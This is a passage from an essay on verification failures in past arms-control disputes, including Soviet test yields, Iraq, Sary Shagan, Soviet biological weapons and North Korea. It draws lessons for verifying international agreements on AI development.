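The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, lies on cold, solid rock that transmits the energy well, so distant stations recorded a higher magnitude for a Soviet explosion than for an American one of the same yield. Seismologists can correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from the Soviet magnitude before they convert it to a yield.

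The largest Soviet tests after 1976 had magnitudes of about 6.2. Without a correction, the formula gives 1.25 × 6.2 − 4.95 = 2.80, which means a yield of 10^2.80, or about 631 kilotons. The estimate falls quickly as the correction grows.

| Correction subtracted from a magnitude of 6.2 | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 631 kilotons |
| 0.2, the US government's choice in 1977 | 355 kilotons |
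| 0.35, another seismological estimate for the Kazakh site | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45, Evernden and Marsh's preferred value | 173 kilotons |

Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, later derived a formula for the Soviet site itself, mb = 4.483 + 0.787 × log₁₀(yield), which he explained in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (1991). For a magnitude of 6.2, it gives 152 kilotons. An American analyst could therefore mistake a Soviet test at the legal limit for one more than four times as large.

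American experts had seen the problem before anyone signed the treaty. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, where the rock also transmits P waves well, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. That error implies a correction of about 0.46 magnitude units.

When the limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force centre that monitored foreign tests began reporting Soviet yields far above it. The Carter administration protested in private, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific advisers unanimously agreed that the estimates needed correcting, but they recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data indicated, to avoid underestimating a Soviet test. As in the earlier false-alarm calculation, reducing the risk of missing a violation increased the risk of a false accusation.

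Soviet tests then grew larger in the late 1970s, which revived the suspicion. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* reported a claim that a test on 14 September 1980 had yielded between 320 and 640 kilotons, close to the first two figures in the table. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused the Carter administration of adopting the correction to avoid challenging Moscow. Its paper *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* added that within a year of the change, Soviet tests again appeared to be about twice the limit. To someone who already distrusted the Soviet government, Soviet scientists would have seemed to be exploiting a loophole that Washington had opened. The tests had grown, but Sykes estimated that many of the largest were close to 138 kilotons, as one would expect if the designers were keeping just under 150.

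From the early 1980s, the Reagan administration said that the Soviet Union had "likely" violated the treaty's 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, and Reagan repeated the charge to Congress in March 1987 (Reagan Library, 1987). Officials also misused the uncertainty of the measurements. Seismologists estimated the uncertainty at a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of readings of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that the Soviet Union could therefore test at 300 kilotons, at least occasionally. But a 300-kiloton test had only about a 1 in 40 chance of giving a reading of 150 or less. If the errors were independent, the chance of three such tests all giving readings that low was 1 in 64,000. In June 1988 the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told Congress that the United States called violations likely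 because it could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt.

In the same year Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reached the opposite conclusion in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, and so did roughly the same number of American tests when measured the same way. Random error would produce such readings even if every test were legal. Sykes later found five Soviet tests between 1976 and mid-1988 with average estimates above the limit, the highest at 170 kilotons. He judged all of them consistent with compliance, but his method could not rule out an excess of 10 percent or less. The accusation of large violations was wrong, though nobody outside the Soviet programme could show that there had been no small ones.

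The governments finally compared measurements in 1988, when each let the other's technicians onto its test site for the Joint Verification Experiment. The Americans used a method called CORRTEX. They lowered a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb and calculated the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up. For the Soviet explosion of 14 September, *The New York Times* reported an American on-site figure of 115 kilotons and a Soviet one of 122. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, calculated 113 kilotons from seismic waves alone. Their uncertainty factor of 1.62 at 95 percent confidence means that the true yield could have been anywhere from 70 to 183 kilotons, so the match was closer than their method could be relied on to produce. The result supported the seismologists' way of converting Soviet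 magnitudes into yields, and with it their lower estimates for earlier tests, although it did not show directly how large any of those tests had been.

CORRTEX measurements of the matching American test in Nevada gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, over the treaty limit, while Soviet seismologists estimated 140. American officials were quick to allow for measurement error when the test was their own, and the State Department declared it "in conformity" with the treaty.

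The Bush administration dropped the charge of "likely" violations from its February 1990 report, and the Senate approved the treaty that September. The delay was partly circular. Under the original treaty, the two countries would exchange geological data and the yields of two past explosions for each testing area only after ratification. Senators held up ratification because they doubted the yield estimates, and this delayed the release of data that could have improved them. Some experts, however, doubted the value of Soviet-supplied yields that had not been independently checked.

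Van der Vink and Paine think the error also survived because it was useful to officials who opposed a complete ban on testing. They argue that these officials exaggerated the weakness of seismic methods and promoted CORRTEX, which cannot detect secret tests, to use up time. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that favoured a complete ban, but a former Pentagon official who had dealt with arms control described the same strategy after leaving office in 1988.

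AI analysts could easily repeat the technical mistake. An American analyst might know how capable a model American companies get from a given amount of computing, and use that relationship to judge a Chinese company whose methods are more or less efficient. Every estimate would contain the same error. A joint experiment could reveal it, for example if each side trained a model of an agreed size and let the other test it. The two sides would have to keep repeating the experiment, though, because training methods improve every few months, whereas rock stays the same for millions of years.

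### Iraq, 1991–2003

After Iraq's defeat in Kuwait, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 687 in April 1991. It required Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, to give them up under the supervision of UN inspectors, and not to develop nuclear weapons. The Council would lift its embargo on Iraqi oil once it was satisfied that Iraq had complied. Iraq accepted because it had lost the war, so the agreement was more a condition of the ceasefire than a bargain between rivals.

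In October 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They had little recent information, because weapons inspectors had left in December 1998. They based their conclusion partly on Iraq's failure to account for all the weapons and materials it once had. Most of the agencies also believed that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium, although experts at the Department of Energy thought they were for ordinary artillery rockets. The agencies also relied on an Iraqi defector known as Curveball, who had made up his account of mobile laboratories for making biological weapons.

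The American-led Iraq Survey Group searched Iraq after the invasion of March 2003 and found only a small number of old chemical munitions. The group's Duelfer report (2004) concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. Iraq had given up its hopes of a biological programme around 1996, when UN inspectors had its main production plant destroyed. The report also concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to rebuild some of these capabilities once sanctions ended. The Americans were therefore badly wrong about what Iraq had in 2003 but closer to the truth about Saddam's intentions.

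Iraq had made its own innocence very hard to prove. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed many of its undeclared weapons without keeping adequate records. This breached the resolution even though it removed the weapons, and it left inspectors trying to count them from fragments in the ground. Iraq admitted the secret destruction in 1992, but until 1995 it denied having had an offensive biological programme. That August Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan, and Iraq handed over a large collection of hidden documents. Kamel told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed all its weapons, which was broadly right, but the documents were new proof that Iraq had been lying and made a deeper impression than his statement.

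A common explanation for Saddam's behaviour, to which the Duelfer report gives some support, is that he wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) uses captured Iraqi records to challenge this view. She argues that a fuller confession would have revealed more past cheating and might have brought more punishment, while silence would have kept the suspicion alive. Saddam's control over his officials was also weaker than it looked from abroad. Officials who had spent years hiding things, and who feared punishment for giving away secrets, did not become open when the leadership changed its policy. Her account does not rule out that Saddam sometimes saw an advantage in ambiguity, but it explains why Iraq still looked guilty when he was trying to clear its name.

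Efforts to comply could be mistaken for concealment. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell played the Security Council an intercepted conversation in which an Iraqi officer ordered the words "nerve agents" removed from radio instructions, and offered it as evidence of concealment. Kevin Woods, James Lacey and Williamson Murray, who studied Iraqi records for the American military, suggested in *Saddam's Delusions* (2006) that the officers were trying to comply by making sure no trace of the old programmes remained for inspectors to find.

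Duelfer and the political scientist Stephen Dyson describe errors on both sides in *Chronic Misperception and International Conflict* (2011). Saddam overestimated American intelligence and assumed that Washington knew he had no weapons. He could then dismiss the accusations as a pretext and see little point in working harder to disprove them. His mistake about his own disarmament was similar to that of Secretary of State Acheson, who thought in 1949 that NATO's peaceful purpose was obvious to Moscow.

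In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), Jervis blamed the intelligence agencies less for their conclusion that Iraq had not disarmed than for their confidence in it. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and had deceived inspectors for years, and it made little sense for Saddam to endure sanctions if he had nothing to hide. The analysts relied on this reasoning more than they realised, and treated weak reports as independent confirmation of it. They also attributed the lack of direct evidence to Iraq's skill at concealment. Jervis thought better methods would have made them less certain, but probably would not have led them to conclude that Iraq had disarmed.

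If an analyst assumes that a country hides banned weapons well, inspections that find nothing will barely reduce the analyst's suspicion, though finding weapons would still confirm it. Suppose the analyst gives an 80 percent chance that the country has such weapons, and inspectors then find none. If the analyst thinks inspectors would miss real weapons half the time, the probability should fall to 67 percent. If the analyst thinks they would miss them 95 percent of the time, it should fall only to 79 percent.

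It took an invasion and more than a year of searching to correct the mistaken belief that Iraq still had banned weapons. An AI developer that destroyed a dangerous model could face the same suspicion with even less evidence to offer, because a deleted file, unlike a demolished missile, leaves no remains for inspectors to count, and they can't tell whether somebody copied it first. A developer that may need to prove a deletion should therefore have the other side, or an auditor both sides accept, witness it and check the records of earlier copies.

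### The laser site at Sary Shagan

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 strictly limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. It allowed both countries to keep testing ground-based defences at agreed ranges, including systems based on "other physical principles", such as lasers. The main Soviet range was at Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan, so a laser there did not in itself breach the treaty. The United States feared that the Soviet Union had a working weapon and was preparing a missile defence.

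In 1985 the US departments of Defense and State published a drawing of a building at Sary Shagan with a powerful beam rising from it. According to the caption, the lasers there could already attack satellites and might later destroy missiles. The drawing was based on satellite photographs, which showed the buildings but not the equipment inside. That November a senior Soviet defence official acknowledged laser "experiments and tests" against satellites (Los Angeles Times, 1985), but the Soviet government maintained that the complex only tracked satellites. The Reagan administration used the site to argue for its own missile defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars".

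Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, proposed in February 1987 to invite a few American scientists and journalists to look inside. In *Reference note*, he told the leadership that the equipment matched the Soviet account and that a visit would expose an American falsehood. The chief of the general staff was undecided. The commander of the air defence forces objected that the Americans might guess future plans.

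Opponents of the visit made a shrewder objection in an internal memo, *Reference Note On the proposal of comrade Y. P. Velikhov*. The lasers used parts from the early 1970s, and one looked "like a museum item". Americans who knew how good Soviet laser research was would conclude that their hosts were showing them old equipment and hiding the real work. The opponents also saw no reason to prove that the Soviet Union lacked a laser weapon that could undercut Star Wars.

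The same memo shows that the public Soviet account was incomplete. One of the two devices was a mock-up of a guidance system for laser weapons, and according to the memo, a specialist would recognise it. The memo also mentions a laser weapon for air defence at the range and a new space-defence project due there by 1991. The Pentagon was wrong about the power of the lasers in the building, but it correctly believed that the Soviet armed forces were interested in laser weapons.

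Ten Americans, including three congressmen, visited the site on 8 July 1989 on a trip organised by the NRDC. *Sary Shagan and Kyshtym* (Cochran, Paine and von Hippel, 1989) reports that they saw 19 ruby lasers of 5 watts each and a 20-kilowatt carbon dioxide laser, of which only 1 or 2 kilowatts reached the device that aimed the beam. The computers used 1960s technology and punched cards. The mirrors had no cooling and were exposed to dust, which a really powerful beam would have burned through their surface. The engineers said they had tried to track a satellite fitted with a special reflector but had never managed to do so continuously.

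The beam was far too weak to be a weapon. Even if all 20 kilowatts had left the building through a perfect mirror 30 centimetres wide, the beam would have spread to about 26 metres across at a height of 300 kilometres. Its intensity there would have been about 38 watts per square metre, less than a thirtieth of that of the sunlight satellites receive. The American missile-defence laser in New Mexico had a power of 2 megawatts, a hundred times as much.

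The visitors also walked through an empty underground hall, 70 metres long, with blast doors. Their hosts said it was built around 1970 for a high-powered laser that was to be powered by chemical explosions. According to Velikhov, in *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear-Weapon-Free World*, the government gave up on such weapons around the time of the ABM Treaty, after Soviet physicists reported that the difficulties were insurmountable. Around 1980 it also rejected a proposal for interceptor missiles in space. Velikhov had an interest in presenting Soviet science as a restraining influence, but the empty hall is consistent with his account. The Americans had detected a real weapons project but had not learned that it was over.

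The Pentagon responded much as opponents of the visit had predicted. Its spokesman said the visitors' videotape confirmed what the Pentagon had been saying for four years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet 'Star Wars' Laser Facility Still Poses Threat, Pentagon Says* (1989). Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon arms control adviser, said the visitors had been duped by a brief look at one part of a much larger effort. The Pentagon was then requesting $94.5 million for its own anti-satellite weapons, which it justified partly by the Soviet threat. Von Hippel guessed that the site had brought the Star Wars programme an extra $10 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Americans Tour Soviet Military Laser Complex*.

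Gaffney was right that the visit was limited. The group spent about three hours on the site and had no laser expert with it. Officials at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) said afterwards that there might be a second laser facility at Sary Shagan, and there was another suspicious complex in the mountains near Afghanistan. The Soviet Union had also broken the ABM Treaty elsewhere, by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, far from the border where the treaty required it to be. But American intelligence experts confirmed from the photographs that the visitors had been inside the building shown in the Pentagon's drawing. The claim about that building was wrong, even if the Soviet Union had laser weapons elsewhere. The Pentagon avoided admitting this by shifting its suspicion to places nobody had seen, but it was clearly embarrassed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Laser Facility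 Seen As No Threat* (1989).

A visit to a suspected AI data centre would be open to the same objection, since the hosts could have moved the important work elsewhere. It would also reveal less about the site itself. The visitors to Sary Shagan could rule out a laser weapon from the mirrors and the power supply, but a building full of chips looks the same whatever the chips are training. A reliable count of the country's chips would help inspectors judge whether work could be hidden elsewhere, but it wouldn't show what the chips at the site were training.

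### The missile gap, the German bomb and AI

Two of the best-known American misjudgements did not follow any agreement. The first was the "missile gap", which American officials began to fear in late 1957, after the Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental missile and launched the first satellite, Sputnik. Some intelligence analysts forecast that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of these missiles by 1960 or 1961, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

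Satellite photographs helped to correct the error in 1961. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on nuclear strategy at RAND, recalled in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, against about 40 American ones. The declassified estimate of September 1961 gives a higher figure of 10 to 25 launchers, but that still left no Soviet lead. Ellsberg concluded that the Soviet Union had passed up its one chance to build a force that could disarm the United States, and that this was hard to reconcile with the belief that it was planning to conquer the world.

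Scientists such as Leo Szilard urged the United States to build an atomic bomb because they thought Germany might get one first. But in June 1942 the German leadership decided against a full-scale effort, because German physicists expected the work to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the arms industry needed the materials and workers. The United States had almost no competition, yet its spending on the bomb reached 0.4 percent of national output in 1944.

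In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), Haydn Belfield, a British researcher on catastrophic risks, uses both cases to warn about AI. Able and well-meaning experts persuaded their government to sprint against a rival that was not sprinting, and so brought dangerous weapons into the world sooner. AI experts could do the same if they came to believe in an "AI gap" with China. Belfield advises finding out whether a race exists before joining it, and being wary of secrecy, which kept doubts about the missile gap from getting a proper hearing. The article also cites the AI researcher Missy Cummings, who warned that a country could fake AI progress fairly easily and lead others to waste money on matching it.

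The article's reassurance about China has held up less well than its warning. In 2022 it cited American dominance in chips, research and talent, and called some talk of a gap "frothier" than the facts. Four years later, Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. An expert who relied on the 2022 assessment today could make the opposite mistake and underestimate a real competitor.

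The main objection to Belfield's argument is that a list of mistaken races cannot show how common such mistakes are. The list leaves out races that governments judged correctly, such as the one for the hydrogen bomb, and accurate suspicions, such as those about North Korea's nuclear programme. The three treaty cases above have the same defect, since they were chosen because the suspicions were wrong. Critics also say the argument relies on hindsight. In 1942 nobody in Washington could be sure what Germany had decided, and a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been far worse than a wasted effort.

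Belfield has accepted much of this. He considers the early decisions defensible on the information available, and the article notes that not all sprints are mistaken. In an earlier version of the argument he gave examples of states underestimating their rivals, including American forecasts that the Soviet Union would need about a decade to build its first bomb, which it tested in 1949. He thinks it is an open question which error is more common, and that somebody should study it. He expects overestimates to be more common, because officials are cautious and alarming forecasts bring arms programmes more money.

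The critics' point about hindsight depends heavily on how bad a needless sprint would be. If losing the race would be 20 times as bad as a needless sprint, a 5 percent chance that the rival is racing is enough to justify a sprint that would prevent the loss. If losing would be only twice as bad, the chance has to be above 50 percent. The Manhattan Project's planners could reasonably think they were near the first case. In the AI race models, where haste can cause a disaster that harms everyone, a government may be much closer to the second, and good information about the rival is then very valuable.

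Belfield's strongest reply is that the sprints continued after the error was discovered. By late 1944 Allied intelligence had good evidence that Germany had no bomb, but the physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project for that reason. The United States likewise kept adding missiles for years after the 1961 estimates. By then both projects had staff, budgets and new reasons to exist, so accurate information that might have prevented them came too late to stop them.

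## Case histories: hidden programmes, and suspicion that faded

A government can also trust an agreement too much. The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons and then built the largest programme in history to make them. Western governments learned its size only after one of its leading scientists defected in 1989. In 1999 American officials searched a tunnel in North Korea and found it empty, while the North Korean government was secretly pursuing uranium enrichment elsewhere. Suspicion between Argentina and Brazil, however, has faded. In the 1980s each worried that the other might build a nuclear bomb, and today their inspectors check each other's nuclear plants.

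### Biological weapons after the 1972 ban

President Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons. By the end of 1972 the country had destroyed its stocks and was converting its laboratories to other uses. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, bans its members from developing, producing or keeping such weapons. Britain's original draft also banned research and provided for on-site inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). A member that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

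In late 1971, with the treaty almost ready, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own programme. It wanted to use the new techniques of genetic engineering to make germs deadlier and harder to detect or treat. Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research, did much of the work. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who interviewed about a dozen of the programme's former scientists for their history, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), put its staff at 65,000. The programme had 40 to 50 facilities, including at least seven or eight reserve plants that could together have started making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

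### What Soviet officials believed about the Americans

Some of the people who ran this programme seem to have thought that the United States was doing the same. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a delegation to former American weapons laboratories that were due to become cancer research centres. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) recounts that the conversion had hardly begun and that Petrovsky complained the visit was superficial. All the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed had attended briefings at which the KGB, the Soviet security service, said that the American programme continued. Some found the briefings crude.

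Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known better, since they saw the raw reports. But military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to the General Staff, which used the figures to get money for weapons from the Politburo, the country's top decision-making body. Lower-ranking officials had no way to check. Soviet readers may also have misread what Americans published. In 1970 a US Army journal ran an article about hypothetical weapons that would harm only certain ethnic groups. In the Soviet Union, such an article would almost always have meant that the government approved of the idea.

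The United States had encouraged the false belief. From 1965 the FBI and the Army fed Soviet intelligence misleading information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to claim that a secret offensive programme was continuing. The National Security Council and the CIA found out in early 1971, and the operation ended by mid-year. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever".

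Researchers disagree about how much harm the deception did, and Leitenberg's own view has changed. In their 2012 book, he and Zilinskas called it "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. They also suggested that it may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later, Leitenberg concluded that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. In slides published by CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland, he noted that none of the Central Committee papers he had seen mentioned it and none of the people he interviewed had heard of it.

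This absence of evidence is a weaker argument against the false messages having influenced the decision than it looks. The papers date from 1986 to 1992, at least 15 years after the decision, and most of the scientists lacked the clearance to know why the leadership had made it. The timing is also consistent with such an influence, since the messages reached Moscow in the two years before the expansion.

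But there is good evidence of another motive. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, feared that Soviet biology was falling far behind the West. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly wrote to the Central Committee urging it to apply the new biology to weapons. Colleagues thought he did so mainly to get money for research. He is supposed to have said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas admits that the quotation may be apocryphal. Former weapons scientists largely agreed, however, that Ovchinnikov was the programme's most influential advocate.

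The deception therefore probably strengthened the case of people who already wanted the programme. It would have been especially useful in arguing against the Soviet generals who considered biological weapons pointless in a nuclear age. It cannot explain why the programme continued for two decades, during which Soviet intelligence never found an American counterpart. Moscow's public accusations don't show what its officials believed. The Soviet government falsely accused the United States of using biological weapons almost continuously from 1949 to 1988, according to CISSM's *Russian Disinformation Campaigns re Biological Weapons in the Putin Era*, and its own documents from 1953 show that officials knew the accusations about the Korean War were fraudulent.

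### How the West missed the programme's size

Western governments suspected for years that the Soviet Union had a hidden biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times, and Moscow accused them of damaging the treaty and détente. American intelligence on the programme was thin, and in the 1970s often of doubtful value, so officials could neither prove that the programme existed nor tell how large it was.

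The Soviet government used layers of cover stories to hide its germ weapons programme. Each Biopreparat institute did some real civilian work, about 15 percent of the total, which explained its existence to local people. Staff with a higher clearance were told that the institute was developing defences against germ weapons. Only a third group knew that the weapons were meant for attack. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia with 4,200 employees, this group had 30 members, according to CISSM. However, one senior scientist thought that anyone with a little experience would have guessed the purpose.

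Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late October 1989 and described a programme far bigger than the British had imagined. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy director, left for the United States in 1992 and published a memoir, *Biohazard*, under the name Ken Alibek. Western governments learned much more from the defectors about Soviet capabilities than about Soviet intentions. Carus (2014), in *Book Review*, pointed out that even the 2012 history contained almost nothing about how the Soviet armed forces meant to use the weapons.

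Pasechnik's evidence gave the British and American governments enough confidence to confront Moscow. According to Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, their ambassadors protested on 14 May 1990, but the Soviet leadership went on lying. Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry, sent Mikhail Gorbachev a selective account the next day, so Gorbachev himself was partly misinformed. On 1 August Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons."

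The leadership that told this lie also made the arms concessions that Andrew Kydd treats as a model of costly signalling. Western officials were right to infer from those concessions that Gorbachev wanted better relations, but they would have been wrong to infer that his government was keeping every treaty.

### The failed inspections

The first British and American visitors toured four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991 and went home more suspicious than before. *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly 2002), a chapter by the British weapons inspector David Kelly, describes the visits. Long negotiations over the terms had given the hosts time to clean up. At Obolensk, near Moscow, they kept the visitors out of the plague laboratories and the chambers for testing airborne germs, claiming quarantine rules required it. At Vector, technicians admitted to smallpox research, and senior officials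 then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts said that sealed milling machines were for grinding salt.

A Soviet team visited four American sites that December. It saw decaying storage bunkers, derelict lines for filling weapons and partly dismantled test chambers, all left over from the programme that Nixon had ended. The team concluded that the Americans had mothballed their capability and could revive it. Kelly considered this conclusion an obvious attempt to match the Western accusations. An observer with no other information would still have had trouble refuting it, because the Americans could have abandoned these sites and moved the work elsewhere.

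Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on a system of visits to one another's sites. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Russia offered access to its non-military biological sites at any time, and that the three governments promised to work out terms for the military ones. British and American officials visited four Russian sites in October 1993 and January 1994, according to an answer in the UK Parliament. At three, they found signs of past weapons work, such as large production lines in buildings hardened against attack.

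The agreement allowed only four sites in each round of visits, so the parties argued about what counted as one site. Two of the Russian plants shared their grounds with other suspect organisations. The Russians offered to open those organisations only if the visitors gave up another site on their list.

The Russians in turn chose to see private companies. Pfizer, an American drug maker, feared for its trade secrets and let them in only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. The dispute turned much of the American pharmaceutical industry against inspections. A visit to Evans Medical in Liverpool went better. The company had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops in the Gulf War, but the Russians believed that it made anthrax. With help from government advisers, it had no difficulty showing them the truth. A well-prepared innocent host can evidently clear up a false alarm in a dual-use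 industry, whose equipment has both civilian and military uses.

The visits stopped in 1994 and the talks collapsed by 1996. Russian negotiators had demanded access to American military laboratories abroad, and agreement on procedures and definitions before anyone could enter a military laboratory. David Franz, an American participant, later thought his side had tried too hard to extract confessions and should have sent more scientists to discuss common problems (Virtual Biosecurity Center, 2011). Gentler talks might have improved relations with individual institutes, but they probably would not have opened the military sites, since the officials who had run the old programme kept their jobs and even Yeltsin complained that they were stonewalling his deputies.

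Russia's three main military laboratories have remained closed to outsiders. The Russian government says it has no biological weapons (NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*), and it now also denies that the Soviet Union had an offensive programme. In its compliance reports, the United States used to say it could not tell whether Russia had ended that programme, but since 2021 it has said that Russia maintains an offensive programme. The U.S. State Department (2025) still gave Russia its own section in the annual report it issued that April.

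Moscow also continues to accuse the United States. In September 2026 Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov complained that the United States and Ukraine had not answered Russian questions about laboratories in Ukraine, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Washington has openly paid for work there to secure dangerous germs and detect outbreaks. That June the departing American intelligence chief, Tulsi Gabbard, had released documents on this funding. Kyiv Independent's *Tulsi Gabbard's last pass to Russia* (2026) reported that the documents added little new but that Russian propaganda networks quickly used them. More than half a century after the treaty, neither government accepts the other's word, and the treaty still has no inspectors who could help settle the matter.

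### North Korea and the empty tunnel

Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors less suited to making bombs. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored the freeze, but critics could point to real gaps in the inspections. The agreement postponed some of the inspectors' other work, including establishing how much plutonium North Korea had already made, according to *IAEA's Activities in North Korea* (1998), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. North Korea also refused to let inspectors take required measures at its tanks of liquid nuclear waste, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Time for a New North Korea Policy*.

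In 1998 American officials began to worry about a huge excavation at Kumchang-ri, 40 kilometres northwest of Yongbyon. The amount of soil removed suggested a cavity large enough for a reactor or a plutonium extraction plant, and nearby dams and a pipeline could have supplied cooling water, according to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*. North Korea said that it stored food there and asked for $300 million to allow an inspection. In March 1999 it agreed to visits without a fee. The United States promised a pilot project to help grow potatoes and was already sending large amounts of food aid that it described as purely humanitarian (Arms Control Association).

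Fourteen Americans inspected the site in May and found a large, unfinished tunnel complex with no equipment in it, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999). The State Department's full report in June concluded that the tunnels were unsuitable for a Yongbyon-type reactor, although extensive changes could make the site usable for nuclear work later. A second team returned in May 2000 and found nothing changed (Washington File's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000)). Neither team established what the tunnels were for.

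A Republican congressional aide had predicted that the inspection "undoubtedly will show nothing", and had added that North Korea had thousands of other caves (Los Angeles Times (1999)). This was partisan, but the reasoning was sound. Suppose an official thought there was a 50 percent chance that North Korea had a secret nuclear project, and a one in five chance that any such project was at Kumchang-ri. Finding the tunnels empty should have lowered the estimate for the whole country only to 44 percent:

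(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) = 0.44

The visit was still worthwhile because it removed a specific accusation that could have destroyed the agreement. But linking access to aid sets an awkward precedent. It gives poor governments a reason to dig empty tunnels that look suspicious and trade access to them for food.

### How far had enrichment got by 2002?

North Korea did have a secret project. In the 1990s it obtained centrifuges, which enrich uranium for reactors or bombs, from the network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, later wrote that Khan had supplied nearly two dozen. The Agreed Framework's freeze covered plutonium facilities and did not mention enrichment. But the Framework also committed North Korea to take steps to carry out an earlier declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment plants, so the project broke at least the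 spirit of the deal.

In October 2002 the American envoy James Kelly confronted officials in Pyongyang about uranium enrichment. The Americans understood one official to confirm that North Korea had an enrichment programme. North Korea later said that he had only asserted a right to have nuclear weapons. The following month the CIA told Congress that North Korea was building a plant that could make enough uranium for two or more bombs a year, perhaps by mid-decade.

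The journalist and scholar Selig Harrison argued in *Did North Korea Cheat?* (2005) that the Bush administration had presented a worst case as fact. He thought North Korea might have been trying only to make low-enriched uranium for reactor fuel. Mitchell Reiss and Robert Gallucci replied in *Red-Handed* (2005) that the country's foreign purchases pointed to a large programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Gallucci had negotiated the Agreed Framework, so he had no obvious reason to discredit it. In 2007 the intelligence official Joseph DeTrani told the Senate that analysts were still sure about the purchases but had only moderate confidence that a production-scale programme existed.

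In November 2010 North Korea showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, a modern enrichment hall at Yongbyon, which his hosts said contained 2,000 centrifuges. This made it very hard to argue that the Americans had made up the enrichment programme. But it did not confirm the CIA's timetable, because the hosts said they had begun building the hall in 2009. Nobody has shown that a large plant was running in 2005, though nobody can rule it out. Analysts have since identified a suspected enrichment site at Kangson, near Pyongyang, where construction began in the early 2000s. In 2002 the Americans were right that a hidden programme existed, but probably too confident about how soon it would produce bombs.

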